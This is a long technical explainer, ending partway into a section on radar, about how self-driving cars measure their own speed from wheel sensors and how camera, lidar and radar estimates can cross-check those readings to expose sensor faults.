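# Detecting faulty sensors in self-driving cars by checking them against the outside world

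## How a car measures its own speed and how the measurement fails

A self-driving car uses sensor readings to calculate when to brake, how sharply to steer and how much room to leave the car ahead. Some sensors face the road, and others measure the car itself. The driving software relies on the car's speed more than on almost any other measurement. A sensor can fail without visible symptoms because a wrong reading looks much like a right one. One way to detect the fault is to calculate the same quantity from evidence outside the car, such as how quickly lamp posts and parked cars appear to pass, and compare the two results. Engineers call this cross-checking, or a plausibility check.

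Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and its wheel sensors report 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car that brakes at a steady deceleration $a$ from speed $v$ stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With firm braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is about 52 m from the true speed of 25 m/s, but about 33 m when calculated from the reported speed. If the car starts braking 33 m before a stationary lorry and holds 6 m/s², it hits the lorry at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The software would probably detect that the gap was closing too fast and brake harder. But stopping from 25 m/s in 33 m takes a deceleration of about 9.4 m/s², which is near the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt and not achievable on a wet road.

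The speed error affects following distance and cornering as well as braking. If the car measures 20 m/s but is travelling at 25 m/s, the 40 m it leaves as a two-second gap is only 1.6 seconds. In a bend, the tyres have to supply 56% more grip than the software planned for, because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed.

### From teeth to metres per second

The usual speed measurement starts at the wheel hub. A steel ring with evenly spaced teeth (a reluctor ring) turns with the wheel, and a magnetic sensor beside it produces one electrical pulse as each tooth goes by. A control unit, normally the one that runs the anti-lock brakes, counts the pulses over a short interval. Dividing the count by the number of teeth gives the number of turns, and multiplying by the tyre's circumference gives the distance rolled. Ragab, Givigi and Noureldin (2025), in *Automotive Speed Estimation*,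 write this as

$$V_w = \frac{2\pi \, r_w \, N_p}{N_t \, \Delta t}$$

where $V_w$ is the speed of one wheel in m/s, $r_w$ its radius in metres, $N_p$ the number of pulses, $N_t$ the number of teeth on the ring and $\Delta t$ the counting interval in seconds.

For a wheel of radius 0.32 m with a 48-tooth ring (illustrative but ordinary figures), 60 pulses in a tenth of a second correspond to 25.1 m/s, and 48 pulses to 20.1 m/s. One pulse more or less changes the result by 0.42 m/s. Counting for longer makes these steps finer but the reading older.

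The control unit then combines the four wheel speeds into one vehicle speed. The scheme described by Ragab et al. averages them, which makes sense in a bend, where the outer wheels travel further than the inner ones. But a problem at one wheel distorts the average. If three wheels correctly read 25 m/s and the fourth reads 5 m/s, the result is 20 m/s. Other designs use only some of the wheels, such as the racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which averages the front pair.

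In cars without anti-lock brakes, the control unit can calculate speed from the engine's speed, dividing it by the gear ratios and multiplying by the wheel's circumference. This calculation has more parameters to get wrong, and it assumes that nothing slips between engine and wheel. Ragab and colleagues judge the wheel-based method more accurate and more robust. Both methods give a wheel-derived speed, meaning a speed calculated from how fast the wheels turn, without any observation of the road.

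### Passive and active sensors

A passive wheel speed sensor is a coil around a magnet. Each passing tooth disturbs the magnetic field and induces a voltage in the coil, so the sensor needs no power supply. But the voltage depends on how quickly the field changes. As the wheel slows, the pulses shrink towards the level of the background noise, so the control unit typically discards passive signals below about 3 km/h. An active sensor has its own power supply and electronics that detect the field itself, so its signal stays strong at low speeds and it can register speeds as low as 0.1 km/h.

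The active type also offers better self-diagnosis. It costs more, has a more complex design and picks up electromagnetic interference more easily.

To see how the errors behave on the road, Ragab's team drove a Toyota Sienna minivan over three routes in Kingston and Toronto and compared its reported speed with a high-grade satellite and inertial system. The variance of the error fell as speed rose. Their fitted curve,

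$$\sigma^2(v) = 0.3095\,e^{-0.1241v} + 0.1477\,e^{-0.0009149v},$$

has one term that dies away quickly and another that hardly changes, so the variance drops at first and then levels off, at roughly a third of the value the curve gives at standstill. They took this dependence on speed as the mark of a passive sensor, and it doubles as a way of identifying the sensor type without the manufacturer's help. It is one vehicle, and the steadier behaviour of active sensors comes from a reference handbook and not from their own drives.

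The cut-off at 3 km/h matters because cars in cities spend much of their time near or below that speed. On the two routes through urban and downtown areas, the minivan was between 0 and 4 km/h for 35–45% of the time, presumably much of it waiting at lights. But a passive sensor gives the same zero reading whether the car is stopped or creeping towards a pedestrian crossing.

### The dashboard shows a different number

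The speed on the dashboard is a poor guide to how accurately a car measures its speed, because the law allows the display to read high but never low. *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), the speedometer rule of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets this requirement and limits the excess to 10% of the true speed plus 4 km/h. Most cars are tested at 40, 80 and 120 km/h. At a true 80 km/h, any reading from 80 to 92 km/h passes. Checks on cars from the production line allow 6 km/h instead of 4.

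Testers check the speedometer with tyres of a type the manufacturer normally fits, at the prescribed pressure. Tyres in use vary, and the speedometer must never show less than the true speed, so manufacturers have good reason to make it read somewhat high.

The driving software normally takes its speed from the car's internal data network, the CAN bus, where control units broadcast values continuously, usually with decimal places. The diagnostic socket that mechanics and add-on devices use (OBD-II) is slower because it answers one request at a time, and it often gives speed in whole kilometres per hour. A camera-based speed could differ from the dashboard reading by 12 km/h (3.3 m/s) even in a healthy car.

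The example car's display of 72 km/h at a true 90 km/h is illegal, but the regulation's accuracy test would not reveal the fault, because it applies to a vehicle type and to samples from production, not to a particular car years later. The 2025 revision adds a driver warning for failures that impair the odometer and that the car can detect electrically. This warning is compulsory from September 2030 for new approvals under the revision, which adds no equivalent warning for the speedometer.

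### What can go wrong with the signal

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, analysed a typical car braking system on paper for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. They found six failure modes and 20 potential faults for the wheel speed sensors, and 121 causal factors that could disrupt the brake controller's calculation of vehicle speed. These are counts of possibilities, without rates, so they are little help in judging which problems are common. The study's scope excluded worn and underinflated tyres.

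We can see which mistakes matter by using the formula to calculate how each would affect a car travelling at 25 m/s.

- Tyre radius. The software holds $r_w$ fixed while the tyre wears. A tyre that has lost 8 mm of tread from a 320 mm radius turns about 2.6% faster at the same road speed, and the car reads 25.6 m/s. Oversized tyres push the reading the other way. To turn 25 into 20, the real tyre would have to be a quarter larger than the software's value, so wear or an ordinary change of tyres cannot explain the example.
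- Missing pulses. Damage to the ring, or dirt between ring and sensor, can swallow pulses. If one pulse in five disappears at every wheel, the car reads 20 m/s. A wrong setting has the same effect: a control unit set up for 60 teeth on a car with 48-tooth rings reads 20% low at every speed.
- Frozen value. New data stop arriving and the software goes on using the last number it had. Becker and his co-authors give this as an example for the anti-lock function, where the controller may stay in its previous state for want of an updated wheel speed. A car whose reading froze at 20 m/s needs only 2.5 seconds of moderate acceleration (2 m/s²) to reach 25.
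- Delay. The reading is correct but late, for instance because wheel-speed messages have too low a priority on the network. At constant speed this does no harm. When the car brakes at 6 m/s², a lag of 0.2 seconds makes the reading 1.2 m/s too high.
- Drift. A component ages or a gap widens, and the error grows over weeks. There is no sudden jump for the software to notice.
- Electrical noise. Interference can add pulses that no tooth produced, which raises the reading, and a short circuit inside the sensor can distort it in either direction. Becker and colleagues want wheel speed sensors to have diagnostics for electromagnetic interference, static discharge and contamination.

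The pattern of the error helps identify its cause. A wrong wheel radius, a wrong tooth count or a steady loss of pulses gives an error proportional to speed, so the error disappears when the car stops and a test at standstill would miss it. A frozen reading is correct at the moment it freezes, then becomes wrong by however much the car's speed has changed since.

Manufacturers set their own limits on the time allowed between a fault and its dangerous consequence, but Becker's team put the typical limit for these brake components at around 150–250 milliseconds. At 25 m/s the car travels about 4 to 6 m in that time.

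### When the sensor is right and the speed is wrong

All the calculations above assume that the tyre rolls over the road without sliding. Wheel slip is a difference between the wheel's surface speed and the car's speed over the ground, as when a wheel spins on ice or locks under braking. The sensor still counts the teeth correctly, but the car speed calculated from the count is wrong. If a car is moving at 25 m/s and its tyres have a surface speed of 20 m/s, the slip is 20% and the measured speed is 20 m/s, as in the example.

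Tyres slip during braking even on roads without ice, because they produce braking force partly by slipping. On the typical curve in Becker et al., friction rises with slip to a peak, then falls as the wheel approaches lock. Anti-lock brakes hold, release and reapply the pressure in quick cycles to keep the wheel near that peak. So in an emergency stop, when an accurate speed matters most, the braking system is designed to keep the wheels turning too slowly to match the car's speed. If a wheel locks, its speed reading is zero while the car slides. Some anti-lock systems let wheels lock on snow or sand, where this can shorten the stop.

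According to *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018), race cars reach up to 20% slip at their best acceleration, enough to bias wheel-derived speed badly. The error in the example is the same size, but wheels that spin under power make the car seem faster, not slower. The 2018 system treated each wheel's slip as an unknown and estimated it together with the car's speed. The 2026 racing car mentioned earlier compares its wheel speed with other speed sources. A large mismatch can mean slip, a failed external speed sensor or a mistake in the software's own estimate, and telling these causes apart is harder than detecting the mismatch.

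### Fault, error and failure

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, distinguishes between these three words, which people use interchangeably in everyday language. The distinction is useful here.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) quotes the standard's definition of a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) quotes the first edition's definition of an error, which is a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the true or correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour. In the running example, a damaged toothed ring would be the fault, the 5 m/s discrepancy would be the error, and the car's inability to stop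 in the distance it planned would be the failure.

Time can pass between one stage and the next. A car may drive for an hour on an empty road with a speed reading 5 m/s too low, and the error has no effect until the car has to brake. A cross-check can detect the error during that time, but a person or a program must then work out which fault caused it.

That reasoning can be wrong because an error can occur without a fault. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of the company's safety-analysis software, notes that an error can also arise from unforeseen operating conditions. Wheel slip fits this description well, since it causes a large error even when every component is sound. On a strict reading of the current definition of failure, a car that overshoots on ice because of slip has not suffered one, since no fault took effect. The first edition of ISO 26262 defined failure more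 broadly, as losing the ability to perform a required function, which seems to include this case.

The difference also determines which safety standard applies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are inadequate for the conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns hardware, calibration and software faults in outward-looking sensors mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as fog to ISO 21448. By the same logic, a cracked ring falls under ISO 26262 and an icy road under ISO 21448. The paper leaves some cases open, such as calibration that has degraded with age, and a worn tyre seems to be another.

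For cross-checking, a fault can be defined as an abnormal condition in a sensor or its processing that can make the sensor's output wrong. Wheel slip does not count as a fault under this definition.

### The other sensors, and why a spare is not enough

Besides wheel sensors, a self-driving car typically has five other kinds of sensor. Cameras record images in which software can recognise objects and follow their movement. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points around the car. Radar uses the frequency shift of radio echoes to measure how fast objects are approaching or receding. A satellite receiver computes position and speed from the signals of systems such as GPS. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rate of turn. It works without outside signals, but small errors accumulate as the software adds up the accelerations.

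A simpler check is to fit a second wheel speed sensor and compare the two readings. This catches some faults, such as a broken wire in one sensor, because the other keeps working and the readings clearly differ. It misses errors that affect both sensors equally. Both count the same teeth on the same ring, the software multiplies both counts by the same tyre radius, and both readings fall together when the wheel slips. The readings would match at 20 m/s whether that speed was right or wrong for one of these reasons, so the match is hardly evidence that it is right.

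A second sensor gives much less protection when the same cause can make both sensors fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sensors goes wrong on one trip in a thousand. If the faults are independent, both sensors go wrong on the same trip once in a million trips. If a tenth of the faults come from an event or shared component that affects both sensors, the figure is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse. Design mistakes are the extreme case. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chipmaker Microchip's technical documentation, points out that basic redundancy cannot prevent them, since both copies would misbehave in the same way.

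Each of a car's four wheels has its own ring and sensor, so comparing their readings will expose one bad sensor. The comparison can miss errors that affect all four wheels. For example, they can all slow together under hard braking on ice, or the software may use the wrong wheel radius.

A speed estimate based on evidence from outside the car, such as camera images, radar echoes or satellite signals, has different weak points from one based on the wheels. For example, a speed calculated from the motion of lamp posts across an image doesn't depend on the toothed ring or the grip of the tyres. If that calculation gives 25 m/s, the wheel-derived 20 m/s is in doubt. If it also gives 20 m/s, most of the explanations in this section are ruled out, but not all, because different kinds of instruments may still share a power supply or a clock.

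## Estimating speed from the apparent motion of roadside objects

A lamp post far ahead of a moving car barely shifts in the driver's view, but it shifts faster as the car approaches. The rate also depends on the car's speed, so a camera can provide an external speed estimate, meaning one based on evidence outside the car.

Suppose a fixed object stands a distance $x$ ahead of the camera and a distance $d$ to the side of its path. The object's bearing $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of travel and the line from camera to object, so $\tan\theta = d/x$. If the car drives straight at speed $v$, then $x$ shrinks by $v$ metres every second and $d$ stays the same. Differentiating $\theta = \arctan(d/x)$ with respect to time gives

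$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{v\,d}{x^2+d^2} = \frac{v}{d}\,\sin^2\theta$$

Biologists use the same expression to predict the image motion that an insect experiences as it flies through a corridor, as in *The role of optic flow pooling in insect flight control*. *The Proof of Innocence* (2012) analyzes the geometry for a police officer watching from the roadside as a car passes near a stop sign. The officer observes the car's angular speed, which peaks sharply when the car is closest, even if its speed along the road is constant.

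A pole 5 m to the side, level with the camera, has $\sin^2\theta = 1$. It passes at 5 radians per second if the car is doing 25 m/s and at 4 if it is doing 20 m/s. Further ahead, the same pole moves much more slowly:

| Bearing of the pole | Distance ahead | Rate at 25 m/s | Rate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 m | 286°/s | 229°/s |
| 30° | 8.7 m | 72°/s | 57°/s |
| 10° | 28 m | 8.6°/s | 6.9°/s |
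| 5° | 57 m | 2.2°/s | 1.7°/s |

The two speeds give rates in the ratio 5 to 4 at every bearing, but some bearings are easier to use than others. If a camera has 15 pixels per degree and records ten images a second, the pole at 5° moves 3.3 pixels between images at the higher speed and 2.6 at the lower, so the software has to measure its position to a fraction of a pixel. When the pole is level with the car, it moves almost 29° between images and may leave the picture.

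### One camera measures a ratio

The formula contains speed and distance only as the ratio $v/d$, so a rate of 5 radians per second fits both a pole 5 m away passed at 25 m/s and a pole 4 m away passed at 20 m/s. A 20% error in distance therefore looks exactly like the speed fault in the running example.

A distance error can make the check report a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one. If the software places the pole at 4 m, the camera's speed estimate will differ from the reading of wheel sensors that are working correctly. The same error would make the estimate match faulty wheel sensors that report 20 m/s.

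Image motion reveals the direction of travel, but according to *A Geometric Observer for Visual-Inertial Odometry using Optical-Flow Constraints* (2026), it leaves the speed undetermined at every instant. Observing more objects does not help, because multiplying every distance in the scene and the camera's own movement by the same factor leaves the images unchanged (Hailu, Gebregziabher and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry*). Engineers call this scale ambiguity.

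An accelerometer can resolve the ambiguity, but only while the car accelerates or turns. The software can compare its reading, in metres per second squared, with the acceleration in the images. Hailu's team show that the information about scale grows with the square of the acceleration, so a car travelling at a steady 25 m/s on a straight motorway gains none. They tested this with a small indoor robot moving at 0.1 m/s along 3 m paths. The scale error was 9.2% on a straight line, 6.4% on a circle and 4.8% on a figure of eight. The ranking agrees with the theory, but such slow, short runs give little idea of the error on a road. *FLIVVER* (2020), which derives a similar method from fly vision, adds that the calculation is extremely sensitive to noise in the measured image motion.

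### Where the distance can come from

Two cameras a known distance apart can measure distance directly. A post appears at slightly different places in their images, and the difference (the disparity) shrinks as the post gets further away:

$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{\delta}$$

where $Z$ is the distance ahead, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $b$ the spacing of the cameras and $\delta$ the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a spacing of 0.5 m, the disparity is 35 pixels at 10 m and 7 pixels at 50 m. A matching error of half a pixel changes the distance by about 1.4% in the first case and 7% in the second. Misalignment is worse. If a knock turns one camera by 0.1° relative to the other, the disparity changes by 1.2 pixels, and the distance of an object 50 m away comes out 15–21% wrong. Nearby objects are much safer to use, since the same knock causes an error of only 3–4% at 10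 m.

Software can use a single camera's height above the road to estimate distances. On a flat road, a point that appears at an angle $\varphi$ below the horizon is $h/\tan\varphi$ ahead of a camera at height $h$. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, a road marking 20 m ahead appears 4.3° below the horizon. If the nose of the car dips by 1° under braking and the software ignores this, it calculates a distance of 26 m instead.

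Software can avoid most of the tilt problem by first reconstructing the road surface from the images at an unknown scale, then scaling it so that the camera sits at its known height. *LG-VLN* (2026) does this for an indoor robot. It fits a plane to the points that look like ground and accepts the result only if enough points lie on the plane, the plane is close to horizontal, the fit is tight and the scale is plausible. It then takes the median of at least three accepted values. These conditions would also catch many bad fits in a car, but not a change in the camera's height. If a full boot lowers the camera from 1.5 m to 1.4 m, the estimated distances and speed will be 7% too large. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) also notes that methods based on the ground plane can be sensitive to calibration and to the shape of the scene.

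Lidar measures distance in metres without any such assumption, but the software still has to match each laser return to the right point in the image, which is difficult for a thin pole. If the two sensors are slightly misaligned, the software may match a pole 5 m away to a return from a wall 10 m away, which would double the estimated speed. Any error in the lidar's distances also affects the camera's speed estimate, so the estimate is no longer independent of the lidar.

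Objects of known size offer another reference for scale, which *Geometry-Constrained Monocular Scale Estimation Using Semantic Segmentation for Dynamic Scenes* (2025) lists alongside camera height and camera spacing. An object covers fewer pixels the further away it is, so the software can calculate its distance from its actual size and its size in the image. If the software mistakes a parked van 2.0 m wide for a car 1.8 m wide, it underestimates the distance by 10% and calculates the self-driving car's speed as 22.5 m/s instead of 25 m/s.

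Trained neural networks can also estimate distance from a single image. *CeRLP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, reports that these methods still make errors on particular camera setups. A network that performs well on one car may therefore need retesting when a manufacturer moves the camera or changes the lens.

### Why the wheels must not supply the scale

The wheel sensors are the most convenient source of scale, because they already measure how far the car has moved between two images. *Gamma-from-Mono* lists speed from the car's odometry as an effective remedy for scale ambiguity. This is sensible for navigation but useless for checking the wheel sensors, because the speed estimate would depend on the sensors being checked.

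In the running example, the car moves 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, but the wheel sensors measure 2 m. Software that triangulates the pole from a 2 m movement places it 4 m to the side instead of 5 m. It then multiplies 4 m by the observed 5 radians per second and gets 20 m/s. This camera estimate exactly matches the wheel speed because the software used the wheel measurement to calculate the pole's distance.

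In a larger system, it can be hard to notice that a speed estimate depends partly on the wheel sensors. *PL-VIWO2* (2025) combines camera, inertial and wheel measurements in one filter, so its output depends on all three. Jacques, Bessafa and colleagues, in *Sensor Fusion of Visual Odometry and High-Gain Observer*, feed wheel speed into the part of their system that corrects the path calculated from camera images. Both systems are designed to locate a vehicle, and using every sensor helps them do that. But an engineer who used their speed output as an outside check on the wheel sensors would be comparing those sensors partly with themselves.

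A reasonable compromise is to use the wheels to calibrate the camera and then keep that calibration fixed. If the software learns the camera's height while the wheel sensors are working, a toothed ring that breaks later will still make the two speed estimates disagree. This method can't reveal an error that was already present during calibration, such as a wrong tyre radius. It also can't reveal slow drift if the software keeps updating the calibration.

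Training can introduce a similar dependence. *Gamma-from-Mono* describes PackNet, a network that learned metric distances using travel distances from odometry. An odometry error in the car that recorded the training data could end up in the network, but a fault that later develops in another car would not.

### Timing posts and lane markings

Evenly spaced objects allow a simpler measurement that doesn't require the sideways distance to them. If marker posts stand 50 m apart, the car can calculate its speed by dividing 50 m by the time between successive posts reaching a fixed bearing, such as directly alongside. The posts pass every 2.0 seconds at 25 m/s and every 2.5 seconds at 20 m/s.

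The result is an average over the last 50 m, so it arrives late. A check that takes two seconds can't meet the typical limit of 150–250 milliseconds that Becker and his co-authors gave for brake components, so the method suits faults that persist or grow slowly. At ten images a second, a timing error of one image changes the two-second interval by 5%. Timing five intervals together reduces this to 1% but takes ten seconds.

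Lane markings give more frequent updates. If a broken line repeats every 12 m, the car passes a dash every 0.48 seconds at 25 m/s and every 0.6 seconds at 20 m/s.

The method depends on knowing the spacing of the posts, which may differ between countries and types of road, and may change at a bend or in roadworks. If a car travelling at 25 m/s misses one post where they are 50 m apart, it measures 4.0 seconds and calculates 12.5 m/s. An error of exactly one half is easy to recognise. The error is harder to recognise where the posts are 40 m apart, because they pass every 1.6 seconds and the software, still assuming 50 m, calculates 31 m/s.

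### Visual odometry

Most camera-based systems use visual odometry, which calculates the camera's movement from hundreds of points at once instead of tracking particular posts. The method has four main steps.

1. Find features. The software searches each image for small patches that it can recognise again, such as the corner of a window frame. ORB, a common method, describes each patch with a string of 256 bits.
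2. Match them. It looks for the same patches in the next image and records how far each has moved. Repeating patterns cause mistakes here, because one dash of a lane marking looks much like the next.
3. Solve for the motion. It searches for the single movement of the camera that best explains all the shifts together. With a source of scale, that movement has a length in metres, and dividing by the time between images gives the speed.
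4. Reject points that do not fit. Wrong matches and moving objects can distort the solution, so the software discards them and solves again.

Many systems, including the one Jacques and colleagues use, store selected images and adjust the camera positions and map points together, so that a signpost visible in several images links them all. This reduces accumulated error.

Boyle, Kühne and colleagues (2025), in *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow*, show how much the rejection step can matter. They fixed an event camera to a car, pointing down at the road from a height of 0.635 m, and drove at a steady 32 m/s. An event camera registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. To reject bad points, the software picked two of the measured shifts at random, calculated the motion they implied, and counted how many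 other shifts agreed to within half a pixel. It repeated this 16 times and kept the largest group of matching shifts. With this step, the speed estimates averaged 31.88 m/s, an error of 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.64 m/s. Without it, the average error rose to 2.3% and the standard deviation to 2.03 m/s.

The recording lasted half a second, so it shows that the method can work at motorway speed but not how often it fails. The scene was also unusually easy, because a patch of road contains no traffic. The sideways distance in this setup is the camera's height, which the team assumed was constant. If the suspension moves by 3 cm, the estimated speed changes by about 5%, so they advise adding a laser distance sensor to correct for this.

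Turning complicates the calculation. The image motion of a fixed point is the sum of two parts, which *Flow parsing as causal source separation* writes as

$$\dot{p} = \frac{1}{Z}\,A(p)\,T + B(p)\,\Omega$$

where $p$ is the point's position in the image, $Z$ its distance, $T$ the camera's velocity and $\Omega$ its rate of rotation. The matrices $A$ and $B$ depend only on where the point lies in the image and on the focal length. Travel moves near points more than far ones, while rotation shifts points regardless of distance.

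The car's rotation can badly distort the speed estimate. In a bend of 250 m radius, a car at 25 m/s turns at 0.1 radians per second. The car's travel alone makes the pole at a bearing of 10° appear to move at 0.15 radians per second. If the pole is on the outside of the bend, the two rates add up, and software that ignored the turn would calculate a speed of 42 m/s. If the pole is on the inside, it would calculate 8 m/s. Visual odometry avoids this error by solving for rotation and travel together. Distant points help because their apparent motion comes almost entirely from rotation. A gyroscope can also measure the rate of turn without using data from the wheels.

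### How accurate cameras are compared with wheels

Wheel sensors are hard to beat when they are working. Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot (2025), in *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?*, combined them with a single gyroscope and found that this simple method could outperform advanced radar-based odometry in most scenarios. They also drove in a heavy snowstorm to provoke wheel slip, and only significant slip made the results unsatisfactory.

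Ragab and colleagues compared speed estimates from wheel sensors and cameras, using the same Toyota minivan, routes and reference system as in their wheel-sensor measurements. They added a stereo camera and estimated speed from its images in two ways, with plain visual odometry and with a version that first labelled the contents of each image and discarded objects that might be moving. They compared the root-mean-square error of each method in separate speed ranges.

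The camera with labelling was more accurate than the wheel sensors between 0 and 4 km/h, but less accurate in the higher speed ranges. Its low-speed advantage reflects the wheel sensors' limits as much as the camera's accuracy, since passive wheel sensors may report nothing at very low speeds. The camera with labelling became less accurate as speed rose, which the researchers attribute mainly to the larger movement between images and the limited frame rate. On quiet streets, the labelling also mistook parked cars for moving ones and discarded useful fixed points. The test covers one vehicle and one camera, but it is evidence against treating the camera as the more accurate instrument at 25 m/s.

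A cross-check only has to be accurate enough to expose the fault, not more accurate than the sensor it checks, and a sensor error of 5 m/s at 25 m/s is large. Newer results come mostly from KITTI, a public collection of drives recorded on urban, rural and motorway roads. Its usual measure is the error in distance travelled, averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 m.

| System | Sensors | Error on KITTI |
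|---|---|---|
| Jetson-ORB-SLAM3 (2026) | two cameras | 0.80% average over eleven drives, 1.64% on the worst |
| UNO (2025) | one camera | 0.69% and 0.61% on two drives |
| DB-VIO (2026) | camera and inertial unit | 1.77% average over three drives |

The first row comes from *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (Roy, Yadav and Jain, 2026), which ran an established program, ORB-SLAM3, on a small computer that draws about 7 watts. Each pair of images took 99 milliseconds to process, just fast enough for KITTI's ten pairs a second. The error was largest, at 1.64%, on a motorway with few distinctive features, a well-known difficulty for stereo cameras. At 25 m/s, that is an error of only 0.4 m/s.

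The other two systems, *UNO* (2025) and *DB-VIO* (2026), use neural networks. Newer methods are not always better on ordinary roads. *VSLAM-LAB* (2025) found that ORB-SLAM2, an older program with no learned components, outperformed two newer learned systems on the KITTI driving dataset.

These percentages are an imperfect guide to speed accuracy. At 25 m/s, a stretch of 100 to 800 m takes between 4 and 32 seconds, and errors that last a fraction of a second can cancel out over that time. Some evaluations also rescale the estimated path to fit the true one before measuring the error, which removes any error in scale, the kind that matters most in a speed check. A single-camera result is therefore relevant here only if the system found the scale without help from the reference. The reference also contains errors. *Place-Revisit Consistency Evaluation of Reference Poses* (2026) compared KITTI's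 official positions with lidar measurements at places the car passed twice and found discrepancies, the largest in drives 08, 02 and 09. Drive 08 was one of only two drives on which Roy and colleagues' error exceeded 1%, at 1.02%.

On this evidence, a well-calibrated camera in good conditions should reveal a 20% speed error within seconds, and probably much sooner. A worn tyre that makes the wheel-speed reading 2.6% too high would be harder to detect, because the camera's own error can be almost as large.

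### Objects that move

All these methods assume that the observed objects are stationary. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s overtakes a lorry doing 22 m/s. If the software treats the lorry as stationary, it will estimate the car's speed as 3 m/s, which is implausible enough to reject. The error is harder to catch with a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 m/s, because the estimate is then 20 m/s, which agrees with the faulty wheel reading.

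A few moving objects do little harm if most points are fixed, since the rejection step removes the minority. But when a large vehicle fills the view, the software can calculate the car's motion relative to that vehicle instead of the road, as *Moving object detection for visual odometry in a dynamic environment* (2020) describes. *Robust Ego and Object 6-DoF Motion Estimation and Tracking* (2020) reported that standard systems fail completely or give poor results in such scenes. More recently, *Breaking the Static Assumption* (2025) reported the problem for lidar too.

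*BEV-ODOM2* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a network that converts the camera image into a view from above before estimating motion, which shrinks vehicles to a small part of the picture. On two public datasets, its error did not grow systematically with the share of moving objects, even when they covered 35% of the image. This fits the older findings, because the fixed background still filled most of the image. It may not do so when lorries surround the car in slow traffic.

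One remedy is to discard every vehicle, but this also discards parked cars, such as those in the Toronto and Kingston tests. *A Stereo Visual SLAM System Using Object-Level Motion Estimation and Geometric Filtering* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking each vehicle, estimating its velocity, and discarding only the moving ones.

However, the software needs the car's own speed to decide whether another vehicle is moving. If it takes that speed from the wheel sensors, a fault in them also affects this decision. For example, if the sensors report 20 m/s when the car is travelling at 25 m/s, lamp posts seem to be moving towards the car at 5 m/s, and the software may discard them and keep the cyclist. It is safer to start with things that cannot move, such as buildings, posts and road markings.

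### Darkness, glare and bare roads

Bright light can blind a camera just as darkness can. In *Bracketing Shows the Way*, Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026) recorded a tunnel exit where the light rose from 30 to 80,000 lux. The automatic exposure adapted too slowly, and almost the whole image turned white. Reliable matches between images fell to nearly zero for about a second, and ORB-SLAM3 lost track in every run. The tunnel entrance did not cause this problem because the light changed more gradually there. Low sun could plausibly have the same effect as the exit.

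The researchers used a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car moving at 4.3 m/s. They recorded four images a second so that the car travelled as far between images as a full-size car would at 32 m/s with a camera recording 30 images a second. The blind second therefore covered about four images. The full-size car's camera would record four images in little more than a tenth of a second, so that car would not necessarily be blind for a full second.

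The researchers also tested cycling through dark, medium and bright exposures as a remedy. With their own motion-estimation software, this cut the error over 5 m stretches from 4.97 m to 1.10 m, but the software does not yet run in real time.

When images give too little information, as when the camera is blinded, visual odometry systems typically carry the previous motion forward. Gamache's team switched this feature off. It is useful for navigation, but the speed it produces is an old estimate rather than a measurement. If the wheel reading freezes at the same moment, both values may stay at 20 m/s while the car accelerates. For cross-checking, the camera software should instead report that it has no current speed, which first requires it to detect that the camera is blinded.

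At night, the camera needs longer exposures, which blur anything that moves quickly across the image. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s, a 5-millisecond exposure blurs the pole level with it over 1.4°, or 21 pixels in the camera described earlier. The same pole 57 m ahead blurs over less than a fifth of a pixel. Using objects ahead of the car therefore reduces blur, but it also reduces the motion available for estimating speed. Headlights also illuminate only part of the scene.

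Fog can make tracking fail abruptly. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, added simulated rain, fog and darkness to 200 images from a KITTI drive and ran ORB-SLAM3 on them using two cameras. Its position error was 0.13 m on the original images and 0.17 m in rain of 200 mm per hour. In fog at night, the error rose from 0.30 m at 24 m visibility to 28 m at 21 m visibility. The example car needs about 52 m to stop from 25 m/s, so it should not be travelling that fast in either fog. Real fog and darkness may cause tracking to fail in milder conditions than the simulated versions did.

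Speed is hard to estimate in any weather on roads without distinctive features. Fresh snow, or an empty motorway between plain noise barriers, may have few points to match. Boyle and colleagues note that their downward-facing camera cannot measure motion over a featureless surface at all. Snow is especially difficult because the wheels are also likely to slip on it.

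## Estimating speed with radar and lidar

Radar measures how fast an object is approaching, so the software can calculate the car's speed without knowing how far away the object is. It also transmits its own signal and works as well at night as by day. The measurement relies on the Doppler effect: radio waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency. Lisus, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Are Doppler Velocity Measurements Useful for Spinning Radar Odometry?*, give the shift as

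$$\Delta f = \frac{2u}{\lambda}$$

where $u$ is the approach speed in m/s and $\lambda$ the wavelength in metres. The factor of two appears because the approach shortens both the outward and the return path. Many car radars work near 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 3.9 mm. An approach speed of 23.5 m/s then raises the frequency by about 12 kHz.

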